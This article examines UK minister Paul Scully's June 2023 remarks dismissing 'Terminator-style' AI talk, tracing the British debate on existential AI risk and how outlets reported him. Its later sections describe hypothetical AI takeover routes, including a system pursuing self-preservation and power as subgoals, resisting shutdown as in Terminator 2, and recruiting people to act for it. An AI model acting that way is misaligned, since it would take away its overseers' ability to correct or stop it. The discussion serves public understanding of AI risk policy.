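# Paul Scully's June 2023 remarks on "Terminator-style" AI risk

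## The British debate on AI risk in spring 2023

On 6 June 2023 Paul Scully, the UK minister for tech and the digital economy, told a conference in Westminster that anyone talking only about a "Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good that artificial intelligence (AI) already does. The phrase refers to the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer system turns on humanity. techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, hosted the conference. Over the previous ten weeks, the idea that AI might wipe out humanity had gone from a specialist concern to front-page news, and the British government had begun to change how it talked about the subject.

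Much of the argument in those weeks concerned existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual fear is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Participants accepted that AI also caused more ordinary harms, such as disinformation and biased decisions, but disagreed about how much attention the extreme possibility deserved relative to those harms and to AI's benefits.

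Scully was a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government had created in February 2023. His statement to Parliament of *Thursday 9th November 2023* gives his formal title as Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State, the lowest of the three ministerial ranks. He had contributed to the government's proposals on AI regulation, according to LBC's *AI has potential to create 'dystopia or utopia', minister says* (2023), but responsibility for AI lay with a colleague in the House of Lords, Viscount Camrose, whom the chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee later introduced as "the Minister responsible for AI".

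### The AI white paper

On 29 March 2023, the UK government published its proposals for regulating AI as a white paper, the form in which British ministers usually set out policy before they legislate. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* listed five principles for anyone developing or using AI. Systems should be safe, secure and reliable. They should be open enough, for their purpose, that people can understand how they reach their results. They should treat people fairly. Someone should oversee each system and answer for what it does. Anyone harmed by a decision should be able to challenge it and get it put right.

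The white paper contained no new AI law or watchdog. Existing regulators were to apply the principles in their own fields, using the powers they already had. In one worked example, a fictional recruitment company uses software to shortlist job applicants. The equality regulator, the data protection regulator and the inspectorate for employment agencies could issue joint guidance on how such a company should check for bias and let candidates contest a decision. A small team inside government would watch for risks that fell between regulators' remits.

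The white paper proposed regulating the use of AI rather than the technology itself. Ministers pointed out that a chatbot poses very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice, so they thought it made sense to regulate the medical advice. This approach works well for harms that arise in a particular sector. It works less well for dangers that come from the underlying model whatever people use it for, which were the kind the spring's warnings were about. The white paper placed no new duties on the companies building foundation models (general-purpose systems such as the ones behind ChatGPT). The government thought it too soon to decide who should be liable for what, and argued that placing too much responsibility on those developers would hamper innovation.

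Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles after a trial period, but would drop the idea if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it. They said they were waiting because early and rigid legislation would burden businesses and slow the response to later advances.

Commentators called this approach "light touch". Freddie Hayward of the New Statesman wrote in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (2023) that the government was cautious about giving industry rules the force of law or setting up a new regulator, because it feared that either would stifle the industry. Hayward worried that existing regulators might lack the power to curb the dangers. The European Union was also close to finishing a much stricter AI Act for a much larger market, and Hayward worried that companies might find it cheapest to follow European rules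 everywhere, in which case Britain would gain little from having fewer rules of its own.

DSIT's white paper mentioned existential risk but gave it little prominence. In a box about the proposed central risk team, the government said the team would monitor unlikely dangers that could do enormous damage, and gave AI-related biological threats and "existential risks" from artificial general intelligence as examples. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the common name for a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) The same box said that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. Elsewhere, the paper illustrated the harms of AI with more immediate examples, such as deepfake pornography, dangerous advice from a chatbot, skewed credit scores and phishing emails. The executive summary opened with benefits, including predicting protein structures and helping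 with climate change, the same two examples Scully used in June.

### The pause letter

On the day the white paper came out, the news was covering a very different proposal, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The institute is a campaigning organisation whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, but the press picked it up a week later. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that it had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* gives the same date for the signature of Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who founded Mila.

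The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety rules. The signatories complained in the letter that companies were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control".

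Beyond the pause, the signatories wanted regulators dedicated to AI, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and official tracking of the most capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power. In the white paper, by contrast, ministers had just ruled out a dedicated regulator and put off the question of liability. The signatories said that they did not want to halt AI development in general, and they looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy what existing systems could do. That passage is evidence against any later suggestion that people worried about catastrophe had forgotten the benefits.

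### Downing Street and "existential" risk

Pressure on ministers grew during May. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google to speak more freely about the dangers. On 13 May, LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) reported that Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist who had advised Downing Street, had told The Times that ministers favoured a light touch even though civil servants had warned them of a possible existential threat. A member of the House of Lords asked for the government's view of the concerns raised by Hinton and other technology employees. Camrose's reply of 22 May, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), began with the white paper and its "proportionate, collaborative approach".

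The tone changed two days later, on 24 May, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of the three companies then leading the field: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory; and Anthropic, founded by researchers who had left OpenAI. Their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), says they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

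The joint statement by the prime minister and three chief executives was the first time No 10 had acknowledged an existential risk from AI, although DSIT had used the word "existential" in the white paper eight weeks earlier. Such a statement attracts far more notice than a box in a consultation document, and this one listed existential risk alongside disinformation rather than treating it as a remote possibility.

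Government policy changed less. In the same statement, Sunak defended the white paper as a deliberately "agile" response, and the safety measures under discussion were voluntary and already being considered by the companies. The companies agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million of initial funding. Its job was both to develop approaches to AI safety and to help the country use the technology.

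### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", like nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to whole societies. It contains no estimate of how likely extinction is, no date, no account of how it might happen and no demand for a pause or a particular law.

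The statement made news because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists first Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Russell also signed. The heads of all the companies that met Sunak on 24 May had therefore signed within a week. The press release notes that no leader of Meta did. The statement drew more than 350 signatures in its first days. Hayward suspected that a single sentence was perhaps the only text so many people could agree on, given how much they differed about where the technology was going. That seems right, and it limits what the list can show. A signature shows that a person thought the risk serious enough to work on, but not much about what they wanted governments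 to do.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in the press release that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions "so that AI risks don't catch us off guard". He compared the moment to the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* quoted him as saying, "We're trying to address these risks before they happen".

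Hendrycks also said more than once that present harms needed attention. He saw no reason why regulators could not deal with "urgent, ongoing harms" such as disinformation at the same time. A week later, the Center for AI Safety argued in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that some remedies would serve both purposes. For instance, making developers liable for the harm their systems cause would cover copyright infringement as well as assistance with chemical weapons. Some academics thought the whole framing was mistaken, including Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, who compared it to a Hollywood plot.

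The British front pages of 31 May carried both the warning and a row over Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages, according to Guernsey Press' *What the papers say* (2023). The government had already responded by then. Sunak reposted the statement on Twitter, commenting that the government was "looking very carefully at this", and told broadcasters that he wanted people to feel reassured. He had raised AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan, and said that he would raise it with President Biden the following week. A Downing Street spokesperson told reporters that "the starting point for us is safety" and conceded that some of the technology was moving so fast that its effects were unknown. The Herald, which printed those remarks, described Sunak as concerned about the risks but wary of over-regulating.

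The science minister, George Freeman, took a similar position. He said the experts were "right" to warn of the dangers but cautioned against a one-size-fits-all approach to regulation, Research Professional News reported. The white paper had already made that argument about regulation, and ministers kept its policy while now publicly accepting the experts' warning. The Independent's *AI could 'kill many humans' within two years, warns Sunak adviser* reported that by the first week of June, Sunak hoped Britain would host a global AI watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, although his government had decided against a dedicated regulator at home.

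### Matt Clifford's interview

On Monday 5 June, the day before Scully's speech, TalkTV interviewed Matt Clifford. Clifford was advising Sunak on the Foundation Model Taskforce and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research. The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons within two years* (2023), a Press Association report, contains the fullest record of what he said.

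Clifford separated near-term risks from long-term ones. He called the near-term risks "actually pretty scary" because people could already use AI to devise biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. The extinction statement, as he understood it, was about what would happen "once we effectively create a new species", one more intelligent than humans. Asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he replied, "I think it is not zero." Returning to weapons, he said that the AI models he expected in two years' time could pose threats that would "kill many humans – not all humans". He wanted global regulation and said that nobody yet knew how to control these models. He also talked about AI curing diseases and helping to bring about a carbon-neutral economy.

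The two-year figure also appeared in a forecast that computers might surpass human intelligence, which Clifford conceded was at the "bullish end of the spectrum". He was far more confident about dangerous weapons than about superhuman machines, but much of the coverage missed this distinction. The Week's *Ten Things You Need to Know Today* (2023) led its 6 June digest with "AI human threat by 2025". Global Player's *The Prime Minister's adviser says AI could 'kill many humans' within 2 years*, the blurb for a programme on which Scully also discussed his bid to become mayor of London, combined the two claims into one, that AI might overtake human intelligence and kill many people within two years. Verdict told its readers that society might have just two years to save the world. The same article gave Clifford's estimate of the chance of extinction as "zero", whereas the Press Association had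 "not zero".

By the afternoon of 6 June, Clifford had said that the headlines did not reflect his views, as LBC and the IET, a professional body for engineers, reported. His objection was partly fair. He had used the phrase "kill many humans" and given the two-year horizon himself, but the headlines left out that he was describing what people might do with AI weapons and that he had expressly stopped short of extinction. In a tweet he maintained that the short-term and long-term risks were both real and needed urgent thought, but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here".

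## What Scully said and how it was reported

Scully made his remarks at techUK's second annual Tech Policy Leadership Conference, a day-long event in Westminster for companies, government and regulators. techUK sold every in-person place and released online tickets to meet demand (techUK, 2023). The programme also covered data policy, online safety, competition and digital skills. techUK launched its "UK Tech Plan" at the conference, according to the *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a newsletter from the civil-society group Connected by Data.

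techUK listed the conference among its fringe events for London Tech Week, an annual technology festival, but the festival itself ran from 12 to 16 June. The dates matter a little because British policy was moving quickly. Sunak used his own speech at London Tech Week to say that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early access to their models for safety research. On 6 June he had not yet said so, and the AI safety summit that Britain hosted that autumn was still only a story in Politico, which The Independent repeated. Scully had less of a safety programme to point to than he would have had a week later.

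Scully made the remarks "in a conversation with" techUK's deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, rather than in a speech, according to Computer Weekly's *Government and industry figures meet to discuss AI regulation*. The secretary of state, Chloe Smith, gave a pre-recorded speech. Walker complained at the event that politicians had a habit of "talking in clichés around technology", and he wanted clarity about how the government would deliver on its ambitions. None of the published accounts includes the question that led Scully to the *Terminator* films, so it is impossible to tell whether he or someone else brought them up.

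No official transcript or recording of the conversation has come to light. techUK's page for the event has neither, although techUK (2024) posted recordings of the following year's conference. The remarks are known only from press reports and an account on the website of Microsoft, the conference's headline sponsor.

### The remarks

The fullest version is the Press Association report that LBC put online at 16:44 that day. "If we get it wrong," Scully said, "there is a dystopian point of view that we can follow here." He said there was also a utopian one, and that "both can be possible". Anyone "only talking about the end of humanity because of some, rogue, Terminator-style scenario", he said, would miss the good that AI was already doing. He gave two examples, mapping proteins for medical research and helping with climate change, and said AI would only get better at both. The first most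 likely refers to AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, though no report says he named it. He did not say how AI was helping with climate change.

Scully then said the government had to "take breathing space" to get AI right for society as well as for the industry. He said many of the white paper's principles would need work "at an international level", and that Britain had credibility there because it was "probably about third in the world" among countries working on AI. He also wanted businesses to feel that they could grow large and stay in the UK.

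Microsoft's *‘Eyes wide open’* adds two remarks that the Press Association did not report. One is that "good regulations help give confidence" and help markets to develop. The white paper made the same case for regulation, and the remark shows that Scully was not arguing against rules. The other is that AI was moving "at a rate of knots" and that the government had to work quickly to deliver "the 18-point framework we set out". Microsoft took this to mean the white paper, but the white paper has five principles. Scully may have meant a different document, since Computer Weekly reports that he mentioned the government's science and technology framework in the same conversation.

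Computer Weekly reported nothing else he said about AI's dangers or benefits. It focused on his answer to Walker about delivery. Scully said DSIT had spent its first 100 days putting the pieces in place and now had to "work at speed, to deliver, deliver, deliver".

Coverage on the same day gave the impression either that the minister wanted breathing space or that he wanted to hurry. The two are compatible if he meant that the government should carry out its existing plans quickly and think carefully before adding to them, but there is no record of him explaining this. Nothing else he said that day suggests that "breathing space" meant sympathy for the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute had requested in March, and his written answer on the pause letter had avoided the request.

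### What each account kept

BBC News and The Independent print the *Terminator* sentence in the same words as the Press Association, including a stray comma after "some", so all three probably come from one transcript. Microsoft's wording differs slightly. In its version AI is "helping climate change", which literally means the opposite of what he intended. But Microsoft also has the odd phrase about the good that AI "is already functioning", which Scully almost certainly said, since two people are unlikely to have invented it separately. The "Terminator-style" phrase itself appears to rest on a single transcript, though there is no sign that he disputed it, whereas Clifford objected to his own headlines within a day.

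The larger differences are in what each outlet included. BBC News' *Technology minister urges caution on AI 'Terminator' warnings* included the *Terminator* sentence but not "If we get it wrong" or the line about breathing space. Microsoft left out all three. City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety* covered the same conference without mentioning Scully.

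| Account | "If we get it wrong" | "Terminator-style" | "Breathing space" | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC (Press Association) | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI could bring dystopia or utopia |
| The Independent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clifford's warning about deaths |
| BBC News | No | Yes | No | Caution about *Terminator* warnings |
| Microsoft | No | No | No | Caution about "dystopian narratives" |
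| Computer Weekly | No | No | No | Delivering existing plans |
| City AM | No | No | No | Licensing; Scully does not appear |

The five missing words, "If we get it wrong", change the meaning of the sentence that follows them. A "dystopian point of view that we can follow" could mean a bad future we might end up in or a gloomy attitude we might adopt. With the condition in front, it has to mean a future, because it describes what would happen if people governed the technology badly. Without the condition, "attitude" is the easier reading, and Scully seems to be describing pessimists and optimists and recommending that people listen to the optimists.

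Microsoft reported that Scully warned "against overly negative narratives", under the subheading "A warning against dystopian narratives". LBC's report, by contrast, opened with him saying that AI could create dystopia if people do not manage its progress properly. The Press Association's reading seems better, because it included the condition and because "both can be possible" describes two outcomes more naturally than two attitudes.

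It would be unfair to conclude that anyone trimmed the quotation to mislead, since reporters often start a quotation partway through a sentence. The BBC's first line is a fair summary of the part it kept, that people should not highlight the risks at the expense of the good AI can do. The caption under its picture, "Terminate the Terminator references a minister suggests", was much less accurate, because Scully had objected to talking *only* about that scenario. Microsoft's version of his remarks was the most optimistic in print, but its page as a whole was hardly complacent, since it gave a good deal of space to Smith's view that there were "real risks and problems".

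The Independent emphasised the danger instead. It had the same full quotations as LBC, but put them beneath a headline about AI killing "many humans" within two years, and opened with a minister warning that AI could create a "dystopia". That opening sentence left out the condition too, although the quotation further down included it. Both articles drew on the same short passage of speech, but someone who read only the top of the Independent's article would have thought Scully was joining Clifford in warning of the danger, while someone who saw only the BBC headline would have thought he was telling people like Clifford to calm down.

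LBC's own headline, that AI could create "dystopia or utopia", is closest to the balance of what Scully said, though it puts quotation marks around words he did not quite use. It also omits his complaint about *Terminator* talk, which was the most pointed thing he said.

Specialist outlets paid little attention to this story. Computer Weekly and City AM focused more on regulation. Three weeks later, Connected by Data published a long review of the month's AI policy, which covered Clifford's trouble with the headlines about him and the "alarmism over existential risks" in the media. It mentioned Scully only once, for failing to make the shortlist to be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London.

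### His other statements on AI

Scully spoke and wrote about AI in Parliament several times that year, and Parliament published his words in full. They help show which version of the June remarks is closer to his usual position.

In February, before the white paper and most of the public argument, an MP asked for the department's view on the safety of human-level machine learning systems. Scully replied on 20 February that the government would concentrate on "real risks arising from the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and did not address human-level systems. But he also promised monitoring of "both immediate and long term AI risks", so distant dangers had a small place in the policy.

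Scully was less enthusiastic about the pause letter. In his written answer of 17 April, he noted that people had questioned whether some of the signatures were genuine and that some researchers whose work the letter cited had apparently raised concerns. He added that the letter was "not expressly targeted" at any government, but did not mention that it asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused to pause. He never said whether he was for or against a pause, but described the white paper's planned central risk team as "aligned with the calls to action in FLI's letter". This overstated the alignment, since a team to monitor risks was only a small part of what the signatories wanted.

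His tone was warmer on 22 May, a fortnight before the conference, in a debate on AI strategy opened by Darren Jones, the Labour chair of the Commons business committee. Scully (2023), in *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework*, called the opportunities "quite staggering" and said AI could make the British economy 10.3% larger in 2030, an extra £232 billion. He then said that Jones was "absolutely right to look at the risks and talk about the dangers", and called for rapid international action. He also cautioned Jones against assuming that ministers saw no need for legislation. These remarks suggest that he did not think talk of danger was a mistake in itself.

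In his answers after the conference, Scully again put the benefits before the risks. On 2 June, three days after the extinction statement, an MP had asked about the risks of emerging AI. Scully replied on 14 June that ministers would listen to "the full spectrum of viewpoints", but did not mention the statement. On 26 June he wrote that the most general AI models could add an estimated $7 trillion to global growth over ten years, but "could also pose significant national security and safety risks". This was stronger language than anything the press recorded from him on 6 June. He gave no figure for the risks, and he justified guardrails partly by saying they would let the country enjoy the opportunities.

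In his Commons speech of 29 June, Scully said that AI could bring "enormous benefits" and that "we must always remember that". This time his examples came from the health service, where lip-reading software was helping patients who could not speak and a Scottish tool was predicting which patients were likely to go into hospital. He added that "there are unique risks, too", and described the coming summit, where governments would discuss how to reduce the risks from AI, including those from "frontier systems", the most advanced models. He also agreed with his fellow Conservative Greg Clark that people should choose their words carefully and keep cool heads about regulation, which probably indicates what had bothered him about the *Terminator*.

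Scully ranked Britain third in the world on three occasions, but the measure changed. In February he said British research was the third most cited. On 6 June he said the country was "probably about third", without specifying a measure, and on 29 June he said it had the third biggest "AI ecosystem", after America and China.

His position on regulation was also changing. In March, the white paper had not proposed any rules for reporting or licensing large training runs, the long and expensive computations that produce a new model. On 20 July he told an MP that new safeguards "could include" such rules, though the government would first have to evaluate any proposal rigorously. Sunak had already told a committee of MPs that ministers were looking at safeguards.

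Against this background, the Press Association's version of the June remarks looks the most faithful. The condition and the breathing space missing from other versions were typical of Scully, as was the enthusiasm. Downing Street took much the same line on the day of the conference, when Sunak's spokesman said the government was "not complacent" about the risks, and that AI offered significant opportunities and could not go ahead without guardrails.

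Scully's claim on 6 June was fairly narrow. He said that people who talk only about the end of humanity will overlook real benefits, and that both a bad outcome and a good one were possible. He never said, then or in any of these parliamentary statements, that catastrophe was impossible. Nor did he say that extinction was a serious possibility, since a dystopia need not involve extinction. He gave no estimate of the danger. By referring to a film about killer robots, he suggested that the idea was far-fetched, but he gave no argument for this that others could answer.

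## How industry, researchers and safety advocates saw the question

Few people seem to have answered Scully directly. No published reply from a named AI safety advocate has come to light, and the reactions BBC News printed beneath his remarks were about the wider argument. Sunak's spokesman was responding to reports of AI's possible dangers when he mentioned guardrails, and Lucy Powell, Labour's shadow culture secretary, was describing the public debate when she spoke of a "level of hysteria". But many other people took a position on the same question in the weeks around the conference, and several argued their case more fully than Scully had.

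### The case for talking less about extinction

The view closest to Scully's came from Neil Lawrence (2023), a Cambridge professor of machine learning and interim chair of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In a letter to Chloe Smith, the secretary of state Scully worked under, Lawrence warned "against being drawn into simplistic narratives around existential threats". He was worried about the direction of the public debate and wanted ministers to proceed with remedies they already had, including an online safety bill, a digital markets bill and a standard for recording how algorithms are used. He also restated his support for the white paper. Lawrence did not say that the threats were imaginary. His letter is dated 6 June, the day Scully spoke, but it does not mention Scully or the conference, so the shared date may be a coincidence.

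Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a better-developed argument about attention in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the same day as the extinction statement it criticised. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. The pandemic was not over, they wrote, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and climate change had very likely begun. If the signatories thought that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they argued, the executives among them should shut their data centres at once. The three thought most signatories believed the danger was some way off and depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. In that case, they said, governments should put more weight on the harms they can already reduce.

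This is a good challenge to the executives, but it leaves out a middle position. Bengio, for example, was 95% confident that superhuman AI was five to 20 years away, and thought governments adapt so slowly that they would need most of that time. Someone who believes this can, without contradiction, keep today's data centres running and still want work on the problem to start now.

Matthew Lesh, then at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, argued that fear of AI might deprive people of its benefits. In *Let's be honest, we shouldn't take those predicting the AI doomsday too seriously*, a City AM column published a few days before the conference, he opened with a line from *Terminator 2* and told policymakers not to take their cue from "dystopian sci-fi movies". He gave more examples of benefits than Scully: ChatGPT had diagnosed a blood condition in a dog after vets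 missed it, a study had found that it gave better written medical advice than doctors, and surgery involving AI had helped a paralysed man to walk. He argued that a licensing system could keep the next such product from the public for months or years. It would also suit large companies, which could afford the costs and get to know the regulators in a way that start-ups could not.

Lesh's point about large companies is his strongest, because people who disagreed with him on much else shared his suspicion. Lazar and his co-authors wrote that the industry leaders who signed were proposing rules that would cement their own power, and compared them to people who want to sell fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". Other parts of the column are weaker. Lesh said there was no plausible scenario in which a computer system ends humanity, but did not examine any. He also described policymakers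 as largely powerless to resist AI, then concluded that the real danger might be people who regulate it out of existence.

A House of Lords (2024) committee later gave some official support to a change of emphasis, judging in its report on large language models that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The committee asked for a more positive vision of the opportunities, which Scully would have liked, and for more deliberate work on near-term risks.

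### Critics who wanted more regulation

Many of the academics who disliked the extinction statement had little interest in promoting AI's benefits. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a collection of comments for journalists, Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield said there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one". He then raised concerns about systems already used in policing, courts, job interviews and airports, many of which researchers had found to be inaccurate and prejudiced. "We desperately need to regulate AI", he said. Like Scully, Sharkey wanted less talk of extinction, but he wanted to draw attention to problems such as faulty facial recognition, whereas Scully wanted people to hear about medical research.

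Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute went further and suspected a motive. She argued that treating AI itself as the danger drew attention away from the decisions of the companies that build it, just when governments were writing the rules. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, thought company bosses would rather talk about extinction than about the erosion of democracy. These suspicions may be right about some executives, but they do not explain why so many university researchers signed.

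The group also disagreed about extinction. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London said that people should discuss and mitigate the risk, but she put fake content, job losses and the concentration of power first. Tony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought human-level AI was not imminent, but said the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now". Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath mainly wanted details. He pointed out that the statement did not explain how eight billion people would die, and that when US senators twice asked Sam Altman for his worst case, he had spoken only of "significant harm to the world". The complaint about the statement was fair, though some signatories had published scenarios elsewhere.

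Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped to draft the statement, answered the charge of distraction that August in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that present and future harms often have the same causes. One of their examples was software that an American health system used to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The software used past spending to measure need, and because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. This discrimination was unintended and arose because the designers had given the software a measurable goal that differed from the one they meant. Brauner and Chan feared the same kind of error in far more powerful systems, and proposed independent audits and public oversight of computing power to address both present and future harms.

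The example shows that the two problems can share a cause. Whether newspapers and ministers have time for both is a separate question, which researchers later tested in experiments. Brauner and Chan also conceded that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. Besides liability for developers, the Center for AI Safety backed another proposal from AI ethics researchers, that people should be able to override an AI system's decision.

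### A small chance of a very large harm

About two and a half weeks after Scully spoke, Bengio responded in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* to the objection that remote and uncertain dangers should count for almost nothing. He agreed that people should discount uncertain risks, but said they must also consider the size of the harm, which for extinction is enormous. He also distinguished "unlikely" from "uncertain", and thought that if a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, people should work out the details rather than dismiss it.

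To make disagreements easier to locate, Bengio asked readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming that governments make no relevant new rules:

- A: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone deliberately gives such a system a catastrophic goal.
- C: if so, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its users did not intend.
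- D: if B or C happens, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose a sceptic puts A, B and C at 10% each and is 90% sure that the defences will hold. The result is 0.1 × 0.19 × 0.1, or about one in 500, which is still a higher risk than most people would accept for a flight. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets about 19%.

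The calculation treats B and C as independent once A is true. Bengio's "catastrophe" includes severe damage to democracy and human rights as well as mass death, so the result is not a probability of extinction. It also cannot be more reliable than the four guesses that go into it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, regard this as the field's central weakness. Risk analysts usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability, but nobody can verify the probability here. The reviewers found many bold claims with little support, and would rather researchers studied how companies and governments actually use AI. Their criticism applies better to the academic papers than to Bengio, because they excluded blog posts such as his, though they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate.

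Bengio worried about catastrophe, but he also called AI potentially "immensely useful" and wanted faster development of it for socially useful purposes. He wrote that people would have to reduce the dangers of more advanced systems to enjoy the benefits. Scully had used those benefits as a reason to move the discussion away from catastrophe, while Bengio saw them as a reason to take safety seriously.

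### What the film leaves out

The BBC explained Scully's reference by describing a "malevolent AI" bent on destroying humanity, but the machine behaviour that worries most safety researchers involves no malevolence. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published in May 2023, Bengio gave the example of someone who asks a very capable system to fix climate change. People are the main obstacle, and the instructions do not make clear what counts as harm, so the system, misinterpreting the request, designs a virus that kills a large part of the population. In his FAQ, Bengio borrowed Stuart Russell's comparison with gorillas, which people are driving towards extinction without wanting to, because they are pursuing other things, such as profit.

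The argument also depends on subgoals, the intermediate aims a system adopts to reach the goal it was given. Staying switched on, gaining computing power and acquiring influence are useful for almost any purpose, so a capable system might pursue them without being asked. Cohn thought it a strong safeguard that people ultimately set an AI system's goals. Bengio would reply that people set the goal but not necessarily the steps. He accepted that the language models of 2023 had little or no ability to pursue goals on their own, but pointed to Auto-GPT, a program that ran ChatGPT in a loop so that it could plan and carry out tasks. A dangerous system would not need a robot body, since it might persuade or pay people to act for it.

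In Bengio's simplest scenario, a person who wants to kill on a huge scale tells an AI to find a way. *Terminator 2* is also partly right about machines, since its computer attacks after its operators try to turn it off, a crude version of the self-preservation problem. But "Terminator" makes most people think of armed robots and hatred, which are easy to dismiss without considering unclear instructions or subgoals.

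Some academics had made the point about the film explicitly before Scully spoke. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a roboticist at the University of Surrey, said in the Science Media Centre's collection that headlines about extinction brought to mind "a terminator-esque AI takeover", but that the real warning was about people misusing AI. He seems to have been describing the Center for AI Safety's longer list of risks, because the one-sentence statement does not mention misuse. His Surrey colleague Andrew Rogoyski thought that a malicious AI could do great harm just by wrecking fragile economies, which would be "much simpler" than the film's version. Rogoyski also came very close to Scully's other point when he said that AI was "already doing great good" in drug discovery and diagnosing disease, and asked whether anyone would want to do without it.

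According to Insurance Journal (2025), Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in October 2025 that AI systems acting without human control could one day threaten security, but he made clear that he was not forecasting science-fiction doom.

### Licences and a possible ban

People's attitudes to the rhetoric did not reliably predict the rules they wanted. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told reporters at the conference that his company would not join "the fear parade" and that people should concentrate more on current problems. He then called for much stricter regulation than the government was offering, speaking from the same stage as Scully. According to City AM, he said that a powerful model, like an aeroplane or a bus, would probably have to pass a safety review and "probably should get a licence", issued by an official body. Computer Weekly reported that he wanted separate rules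 for applications, the models underneath them and the data centres that run the models. According to Microsoft, he also told the audience that no country should completely trust a set of companies, and that people must be able to slow the technology down or turn it off.

That last requirement concerns loss of control, whatever Smith thought of the parade. Microsoft was not united on the rhetoric. Fortune (2023) noted that its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed the extinction statement. The company also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It was a major investor in OpenAI and could easily afford a licensing process that might defeat a smaller rival, which was Lesh's objection to its plan.

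Powell, too, thought the public debate hysterical and AI's opportunities real, yet wanted the government to license AI as it does medicines and nuclear power. Fox News' *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'* quotes her as saying her "real point of concern" was the lack of any regulation of large language models. At the conference she called the white paper a "damp squib", though she admitted that licences might shut out smaller companies and create monopolies. By contrast, Bea Longworth of the chipmaker Nvidia said techUK's members generally saw the white paper as a balanced middle ground between European and American policy. She feared that politicians' "need to be seen to be doing something" would overtake it.

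Some critics of the warnings about AI were also wary of regulation. Lesh disliked both the rhetoric and the licences. Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who had become Meta's president of global affairs, called the public's fears a "moral panic" that November and warned against premature regulation, Fortune (2023) reported. But Sharkey, who denied the existential threat more flatly than any of them, was desperate for regulation. A person can want licences and audits without fearing extinction, because bias, fraud or cyberattacks can justify them.

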